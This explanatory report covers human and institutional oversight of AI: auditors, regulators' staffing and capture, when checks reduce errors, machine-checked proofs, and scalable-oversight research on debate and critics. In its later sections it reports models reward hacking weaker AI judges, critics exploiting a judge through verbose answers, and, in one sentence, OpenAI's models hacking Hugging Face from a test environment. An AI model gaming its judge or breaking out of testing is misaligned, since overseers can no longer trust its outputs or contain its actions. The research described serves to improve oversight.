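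Having staff answer before they see the AI's output takes time, which may remove much of the reason for using AI. As a compromise, a hospital or firm could require it for a random tenth of cases. This would provide a continuous record of unaided performance and give staff some regular practice.

### Must an overseer be able to do the job unaided?

The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) proposes that every organisation that relies on human oversight test whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. Its example is a lawyer who has reviewed AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any, and who may no longer notice when an important clause is missing.

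The test makes sense for anyone who has to take over when the system fails, such as a pilot. It also suits work where checking an answer takes much the same reasoning as producing it, such as a difficult diagnosis. But passing it doesn't make someone a good overseer. The AI's output often led the physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues to abandon correct answers they had just reached unaided.

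Not every overseer needs to be able to do the task themselves. Some checks take much less skill than the task, such as looking up whether a cited case exists. Other overseers never check individual outputs. A hospital safety officer who tracks how often a scan-reading tool misses bleeds needs statistics and reliable records, but doesn't need to know how to read a scan.

Applied strictly, the test would also rule out human oversight of the most capable systems. The World Economic Forum article itself reports that the leading model scores about 94% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, while human experts score about 65%. Without AI help, those experts could not match the model even if they practised every day.

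A more workable rule would require unaided skill only where the check depends on it. The radiologist who signs each report should have to pass a regular test of reading scans without AI, but the safety officer shouldn't. Still, the safety officer's records are reliable only if the diagnoses in them are correct. Later scans or surgery will often show whether a patient had a bleed, but no such result will show that a contract lacks an important clause. A law firm that uses AI for drafting would therefore still need some lawyers who regularly write contracts themselves.

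## Do auditors and regulators have the people to inspect AI?

The skills auditors and regulators need depend on what they inspect. A financial auditor who uses AI to search a company's accounts has to judge whether the tool's output is good enough evidence that the accounts are right. An auditor hired to examine an AI system, such as one that scores job applicants, has to obtain suitable data, choose the tests, and report results the client may not like. A regulator has to decide whether a company has broken the law. For the most advanced models, this can mean testing a model independently, noticing what the company left out of its documents, and defending the conclusion in court.

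### Financial auditors who use AI

In *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reviewed how the country's six largest audit firms approve and monitor their automated tools. Some of these tools use machine learning to check every entry in a company's ledger for anything unusual. The FRC found that all six firms had a process for testing tools before release, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing.

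Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on its approval form, while the others relied on training and guidance. One firm re-approved every tool at least every three years. Most of the others did so only after a change, and usually relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice the change. That may be adequate for a program that matches invoices to payments, but it may not be for a chatbot, whose underlying model can change several times a year.

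The review describes the firms' answers from spring 2024, when they were still planning extra checks for AI. The FRC looked at policies and a small sample of tools, but did not test whether auditors caught the tools' mistakes. The review therefore found a lack of measurement, but did not establish that the audits were bad.

The FRC has since published guidance on generative AI and on agents. Its worked examples include summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts to check when a company should record revenue, according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*. The guidance leaves the amount of checking to the auditor's professional judgment. RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI* lists staff education and human review as possible safeguards. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* stresses that the human auditor is always ultimately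 responsible.

Responsibility gives auditors a reason to check AI's work, but not necessarily a way to do it. If an AI summary of meeting minutes leaves out a lawsuit, an auditor who reads only the summary can't tell that anything is missing. An audit firm could measure this risk fairly cheaply by running its AI tools on old audits in which someone later found a serious error.

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, reported in July 2024 that audit firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research. The board relied on what the firms told it, and the models they used then were far weaker than today's.

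### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law on auditing AI systems. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of an algorithm for bias. N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that employers that use an automated tool to assess candidates must commission an audit every year, publish a summary on their website and give candidates at least 10 business days' notice. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, with fines that start at $500.

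Under the city's rules, the auditor's main task is to compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often to get the impact ratio. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

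A spreadsheet can do this calculation, but interpreting the result takes more skill. With only 200 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.51 to 1.10, so the tool might be badly biased against women or slightly favour them. The rules don't require the auditor to report such an interval, and they don't set a passing score, although US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

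The audit also leaves out age and disability, and doesn't test whether the tool identifies good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but with enough applicants its ratios would be close to 1 for every group.

Few employers seem to have published an audit under New York City's Local Law 144. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision and lets each employer judge whether its tool does that. The city has no register of the tools in use, so nobody knows how many audits there should have been.

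In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The difference is large, although one company can account for several instances and none had been proved to be a violation.

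DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised the responsible department's compliance reviews and handling of complaints. The department did little to look for violations on its own. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), it had trouble finding them when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. It could hardly rely on complaints from applicants, who often didn't know that a tool had screened them. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the recommendations.

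Much of this failure had little to do with technical knowledge. An inspector who knows nothing about machine learning can see that a website has no audit summary, or that the summary lacks a required figure. Finding an employer that hides its tool is harder, but it mostly requires the power to demand records and the time to read them. The city would need statisticians to judge the quality of the published audits, which is harder than the checks it was already doing poorly.

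### Auditors without a profession

A financial auditor in the UK must pass exams, train under supervision, register and follow published standards. The Financial Reporting Council inspects the work and can fine the firm. Someone who audits a hiring tool in New York must be independent of the employer and the tool's maker, but needs no licence, exam or minimum experience.

Without agreed standards, an audit's result can depend on who does it. One auditor might insist on recent data from the employer, while another accepts older data from the vendor. Both can publish a ratio of 0.9, and a job applicant cannot tell which is more reliable. An employer can also choose the less demanding auditor, who is probably cheaper. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved with the New York law and found that its vague definitions had left auditors, vendors and employers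 to decide among themselves what the law meant in practice.

Licensed auditors can still do bad work, but a regulator can punish them for it. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. Germany's audit regulator then examined the work, and in 2023 it fined EY and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other important clients. No equivalent body can inspect a careless AI auditor's files or stop the auditor from working, though a draft bill in Congress would license auditors of advanced models.

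### Powers in Brussels, testers in London

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers over the makers of advanced AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of general-purpose models and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

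*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the EU AI Act's enforcement powers took effect. Earlier in the year, the Commission put the number at over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* adds that most of those in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The rest of the office includes lawyers, economists and people who promote European AI, so its total headcount is a poor measure of its ability to test a model.

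The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together have 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the two units.

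These targets are educated guesses, because no regulator has done this job before. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Only a few of them make the most advanced models, so a team of 36 could study those companies quite closely. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office. The same people would find it much harder to test every new version, respond to incidents and build a case that survives an appeal by a company with hundreds of lawyers.

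More staff also wouldn't resolve gaps in the law. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models began in a test environment, and the Act generally exempts testing before release. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), this left enforcement unclear. National authorities, rather than the AI Office, oversee most hiring and medical tools, and some of those authorities started work late.

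The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 200 staff across research, engineering, policy and national security, according to its job advert *Director*. That is about five times the size of the EU's safety unit, though not all of them test models. However, AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so it can't compel a company to hand over a model or fix a flaw.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, lacks powers and staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff, implying that the US center has fewer than 70. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's regular funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. A loan has raised the total to about $15 million.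 IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the center needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee, including overheads, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

| | Staff | Pay for technical staff | Own powers over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | over 140, about 40 of them in the safety unit | from roughly €4,000 a month on contract | can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |
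| UK AI Security Institute | about 200 | £105,000 to £145,000 a year in 2025 adverts | none |
| US center | probably fewer than 70 | up to $195,200 a year on the ordinary federal scale | none |

The pay figures are hard to compare. The EU figure is basic pay at the bottom of the highest contract category, and experienced recruits start higher. EU staff also pay no national income tax and may receive allowances, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller than it looks.

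According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. This is one sign of the UK institute's technical strength. The comparison is imperfect, because companies choose what to publish and some American findings may be secret, but it is consistent with the difference in the two bodies' resources.

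The US center's testing also seems to have had little effect on the government's biggest AI decision of the year. In June, the Commerce Department, the center's parent agency, forced Anthropic to withdraw its model, which the center had apparently tested days earlier. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. The center is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain its limited influence.

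### How the UK pays its testers

The UK institute's exemption from civil service pay limits is narrower than people often say. The most senior grade listed in a 2025 advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, pays £145,000, of which £68,770 is base salary and £76,230 is a "technical talent allowance". One of the lower grades offers £105,000 to £115,000 on a base of £55,805, according to JobLeads' *Research Engineer- Control Team*.

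AISI's *Workstream Lead*, a 2026 advert, places the job outside the civil service's standard pay framework for digital specialists because the role requires "in depth technical expertise in frontier AI safety". But AISI still faces some limits on pay. When it advertised for someone to work on pay, it listed familiarity with "Civil Service pay constraints" as desirable and wanted that person to make progress on senior pay and technical allowances.

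The institute also has an exception to the rules on open competition for civil service jobs. Leading AI researchers are used to starting work about a week after they apply, and few government departments can hire that fast. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Commission approved a class of posts in advance, within set limits. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission monitors the appointments and publishes the senior ones.

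The two exceptions together seem to have worked, if the aim was to build a large technical team quickly. The drawbacks are that a tester may earn more than twice as much as an equally senior civil servant in the same office, and that less competitive hiring makes it easier to give jobs to friends. Leading AI companies can still pay several times as much, so the institute also depends on people who want to do public work.

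The US center could nearly match British salaries on the ordinary federal scale, which tops out at $195,200, although IFP thinks the center would need to pay senior researchers more. Its total budget limits it more than the pay scale does. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed raising the budget to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what the center would need, according to FedScoop.

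### Dependence on the companies

Even a well-staffed regulator gets much of its information from the companies it supervises. Those companies keep a lot of what they know about advanced models secret because they are competing, and IFP complains that briefings for policymakers are infrequent and usually "high-level and sanitized". Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos to selected organisations, the US agency that protects power grids and other critical infrastructure still didn't have access to it.

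The US center depends on voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It is also officially the industry's main point of contact in the government, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to get future models has a reason to judge its current models leniently. In Europe, the AI Office can demand access, which removes much of this problem.

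But even with access, regulators still have to judge what a company should have tested. Martino Lena argues that developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Suppose a company tries for two weeks to make its model help with a cyberattack, fails, and reports that the model is safe. A regulator can confirm that the company ran the test, but needs experienced testers to judge whether a third week would have changed the result. Lena proposes a public list of such choices, on which each company would have to show what it decided but would remain free to decide as it liked. This would make companies easier to compare, but the AI Office would still need staff who can recognise a bad choice.

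Companies supply some of the government's tests too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test by Scale AI meant to help agencies judge how much risk a model poses in chemistry. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The stake doesn't make the test bad, but the government needs chemists who can check whether Scale left out dangerous questions.

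Governments also borrow staff. GovExec (2026) reports that under a programme called the US Tech Force, companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir in effect lend employees to federal agencies for a limited time and guarantee that they can return to their old jobs. The programme covers much more than AI oversight, but it could be an awkward way to staff an agency that inspects those companies.

### Capture, and where else to find experts

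Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Even without bribes, officials may go easy on a company because they hope to work there, or because they have spent so long with its staff that they see problems the same way.

Patent examiners, like AI testers, are technical specialists who judge companies' work. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents seemed to be of lower quality. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues mostly pointed the other way. It found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who went on to work for law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill. An AI tester could impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw or by being easy to deal with.

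Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, mentioned by Martino Lena, risks the second kind of capture. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its performance. He reported that its staff had been too deferential to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks. A team inside an AI company would learn much more than one reading documents in Brussels, so the proposal may still be worth trying if the staff rotate often and an outsider reviews their conclusions.

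The case for hiring overseers from AI companies, despite the fear of capture, is that hardly anyone else has built or tested a leading model. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at the US center, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, also worked there. The UK institute has still found flaws in OpenAI's models, which suggests that people from industry can find problems with a former employer's products. This is weaker evidence about whether they would enforce rules against that employer, because a company usually benefits when a tester privately reports a flaw before release but doesn't benefit from a fine.

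Excluding people with industry experience can also weaken a regulator. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the US center, then picked someone else (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Burns lasted four days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The department gave no detailed reason for replacing Burns, but Representative Ro Khanna, asking in August why the center had no permanent leader, wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic (Khanna, 2026).

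Politicians, like companies, can threaten a regulator's independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the agency's senior officials would move to the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the government could alter or play down the agency's findings to please the industry, while others expect the move to give the agency more influence and perhaps more money. In June the administration stopped the agency from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. If the results stay secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has softened them.

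For staff, the most useful distinction is between people who have left a company and people on loan from it. Former employees can sell their shares and agree not to return for a few years, but employees on loan expect to go back. Regulators could reasonably hire former employees and keep those on loan away from enforcement. Even former employees pose a difficulty in a unit of 36, because the person who knows most about OpenAI's systems may have worked there. A workable compromise would let that person explain the systems to colleagues, who would then decide whether to propose a fine.

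## When can someone less skilled than the system still check it?

Even a regulator with excellent testers will have to check systems that do some of the work better than its staff can. Whether the check helps depends on how many of the system's mistakes the overseer fixes, how many of its right answers they wrongly change, and whether the work is easier to check than to do.

### The arithmetic of a useful check

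An overseer lowers a system's error rate only if they fix more answers than they spoil. Suppose the system is wrong in a share e of cases, and the overseer corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly overturns a share f of its right answers. After the check, the share of wrong answers is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f, which is lower than e only if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·f.

An overseer with c = 60% and f = 5% sounds competent, since they catch most errors and leave 95% of right answers alone. The table shows what this overseer does to 1,000 answers from two systems.

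| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the check | 50 | 10 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 6 |
| Right answers overturned | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| Errors after the check | 67.5 | 53.5 |
| Check reduces errors only if f is below | 3.2% | 0.6% |

The overseer's changes raise the number of errors from 50 to about 68 with the weaker system, and from 10 to about 54 with the better one. To reduce errors with the better system, the overseer would have to overturn right answers less than about an eighth as often as they do now. An overseer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them after an update makes the system more accurate. Few employers know the rates c and f for their own staff, although researchers have measured similar rates for physicians.

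Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the system approves prescriptions, and its only errors are dangerous prescriptions that it lets through. At an error rate of 5%, the overseer stops 30 dangerous prescriptions and holds up about 48 safe ones. If a dangerous prescription can kill someone and holding up a safe one means a pharmacist has to make a phone call, the check is well worth having, even though it increases the number of errors. For this overseer, the check reduces total harm if a missed error does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a mistaken override. With the better system, a missed error would have to do more than 8 times as much harm.

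Checking can also do more harm than good, even when it reduces the number of errors, if a mistaken override is more harmful than a missed error. For example, a mistaken override might send a healthy person for surgery, while a missed error would be found at next month's appointment.

### Choosing which cases to check

An overseer doesn't have to review everything, so the relevant e is the error rate among the cases they do review. Someone who would make the results worse by checking every answer can improve them by checking only the doubtful ones. Faas and colleagues asked experts to oversee an AI grader, and the experts came to favour checking a selection, such as tests with zero or full marks and unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse. The exercise did not show whether the AI did do worse on those cases.

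A system's own confidence can be a better guide. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI fact-checker assess 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. People recruited online, who were not trained fact-checkers, rated the same sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, versus 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

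On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, however, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The 280 sentences were 15% of the total but contained nearly half of the AI's errors, so people who were worse than the AI overall could still improve on it. The researchers picked the cut-off from among those that worked best on these sentences, which probably overstates the accuracy a little. The method also fails when a system is confidently wrong, because the case never reaches a person.

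Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they did much better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from websites, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. This help brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again.

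In a later round, unaided individuals had improved to 82.7% accuracy across all the sentences. The quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate on the difficult sentences. An employer who gives reviewers an AI assistant should therefore keep testing whether it helps.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

Some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. It takes a while to discover that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but only a few seconds to multiply the two numbers. For tasks like this, an overseer can have a c close to 100% and an f close to zero without being able to do the task.

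Computer-checked proofs extend this advantage to some of the hardest work in mathematics and software. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI will have to try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it much more thoroughly than they could the AI.

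Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much easier it can be to understand a theorem than to read its proof. It states that no positive whole numbers x, y, z and n satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, which a teenager can understand. Anthropic has produced a Lean proof of it that runs to about 13 million lines, most of them machine-written. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days. Anthropic also ran the proof through a second, independent checker and compared its statement of the theorem with the one in Lean's public library.

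According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, several early attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the project, and about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts. This history doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, though it might alarm a human referee.

Anthropic has since applied the approach to ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years. A security officer who could not write these proofs can still run the program that checks them.

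### Did the AI prove the right thing?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is the right one to prove. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of customers, and asks an AI to prove that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement. The company should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input.

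The same caution applies to Anthropic's software proofs. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A buyer who hears only that the library is "verified" could easily assume that the proof rules out these problems too.

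In *Updates*, the developer gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers against trusting an AI-written Lean proof just because it compiles. The developer keeps the theorem statements in a separate folder and uses tools to compare the finished proof with them. A person then needs to read only the statements, and the AI can't pass by proving something slightly different.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for software in general. Reviewers can judge the decisions and requirements that an AI's changes have to satisfy, even though they can't judge every change, because these are short, stable and far fewer than the changes. The article adds that an AI may predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer and still have no right to make it, since the project's owners are responsible for the cost and risk. This is an untested opinion,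 but it explains why a less skilled person might keep the final say.

The approach works only where people can specify what they want precisely enough for a machine to check. Nobody has a formal definition of a sound business forecast or a good patient care plan. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that human oversight is hardest to scale up where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. For example, an AI can write a five-year market forecast in a minute, but people may have to wait five years to find out whether it was right.

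Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a different objection in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem usually meant finding new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified until students could learn them. A proof that no person has read doesn't produce this understanding by itself.

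Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups already depends on thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

An inspector checking whether a program can crash needs a valid proof more than an insight, so the medallists' objection matters less for a single check than for deciding what to check next. Someone who doesn't understand how attackers break into software can't tell which properties are worth proving, and people may lose that understanding if they never study the AI's proofs.

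### Helping non-experts to supervise

Most work has no proof checker. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems, usually with help from AI. Researchers often test these methods by "sandwiching", which *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains. A non-expert uses the method to supervise a strong model, and an expert who took no part in the work then grades the result. The method works if the result comes close to what the model would have produced under an expert's supervision.

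In an early sandwiching experiment, published in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the chatbot or people working alone. But sandwiching requires an expert who can grade the answers, so it can't directly show whether a method would work on a problem that no expert can judge.

Several experts can combine what they know to check a system that none of them could check alone. A heart specialist who can't identify a patient's rare disease may still be able to rule out a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial judgments to estimate an AI system's accuracy.

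Suppose each question has four possible answers and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the AI is wrong, there is a one-in-three chance that it picked the answer the specialist ruled out. If the AI picks the ruled-out answer on 5% of the questions, it is probably wrong on about 15%. This method estimates the AI's error rate without anyone knowing the right answers, but it identifies only a third of the mistakes. It also depends on specialists ruling out each wrong answer equally often, and in practice they might mostly rule out the obvious ones.

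### Debate between AI systems

The best-known method of scalable oversight is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI, decides between them. As in court, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In experiments before 2025, debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information, debate had little or no benefit.

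Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people judge unfamiliar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser instead argued for one statement, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

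The judges started below 50% partly because the researchers made sure about half of them held a mistaken belief about the subject. With about 90 people in this part of the experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the final figure runs from roughly 47% to 67%, so they may have ended up doing no better than chance. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but not that it makes people reliable judges.

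Combining several people's votes, weighted by how confident they were, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before a final answer did not improve accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time, so an organisation could accept those judgments and send the others to someone else.

Weaker AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that wants to replace human judges with cheap AI judges can't assume that results from people will hold for AI.

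### When a critic helps

Debate seems to work only if the judge can get something useful out of it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A critic, another copy of the model, agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of strong and weak models, the judge did better with a critic than with the solver alone. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

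The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked what the critic had said. Without a critic, one of the judges that didn't benefit checked the work itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%, because it mostly summarised the argument. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the same thing could plausibly happen to a busy human reviewer who receives a well-written critique.

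Where the critic did help, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right ones as before. In the earlier arithmetic, c rose while f stayed roughly the same, which is what an overseer of an accurate system needs. Wrongly accepting a solution is also the worse mistake when the judge's verdicts train a model, because it rewards flawed reasoning. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first comment, and further rounds of argument hardly changed the verdicts. A hospital or law firm trying this could therefore start with a single independent critique.

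### Training a model under a weaker judge

Further rounds may be more useful in training. Companies increasingly train a model by having another AI judge its answers and rewarding the answers the judge approves. The model can then learn to win approval without being right, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge evaluating its solutions. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

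The 2-point gain is small, but keeping accuracy from falling is valuable. On work without an answer key, developers couldn't see when accuracy had started to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

The researchers also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning first and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The model learned to exploit this judge faster, but letting the model answer the criticism restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and one round of criticism.

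In early tests, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. That fixed the problem but leaves little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. It is also unclear how well a method tested on mathematics would work where nobody can look up the answer.

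### Letting the advisers settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried replacing debate with cooperation. Two AI advisers that disagree look for the exact point on which their answers depend, and either may change its answer. On expert-level questions, AI judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with debate.

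The judge's accuracy under this method is approximately P + D·q, where P is the chance that both advisers settle on the right answer, D is the chance that they still disagree at the end, and q is the chance that the judge then picks the right side. In a debate, neither adviser is allowed to give way, so P is zero, D is 1, and the judge's accuracy is approximately q, which is close to 50% for a very weak judge.

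Suppose instead that the advisers agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 20% and disagree in 30%. A judge who accepts whatever they agree on and otherwise flips a coin will be right 65% of the time without understanding anything. The method therefore works well for getting better answers from honest advisers, but it is a poor test of their honesty. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that a dishonest one would undermine debate as well.

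### What happens as the gap grows

None of these results guarantees that a method will keep working as the skill gap between AI systems and their judges grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this by having AI models of different strengths debate and judge one another. They used Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. If the debater trying to mislead the judge is rated D points above the judge, the judge's chance of success is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), which is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the gap is 400 points.

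However, ratings for debate can differ from ratings for general ability. In the main test, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading a judge. This suggests that improving the judge can help even against a much stronger debater.

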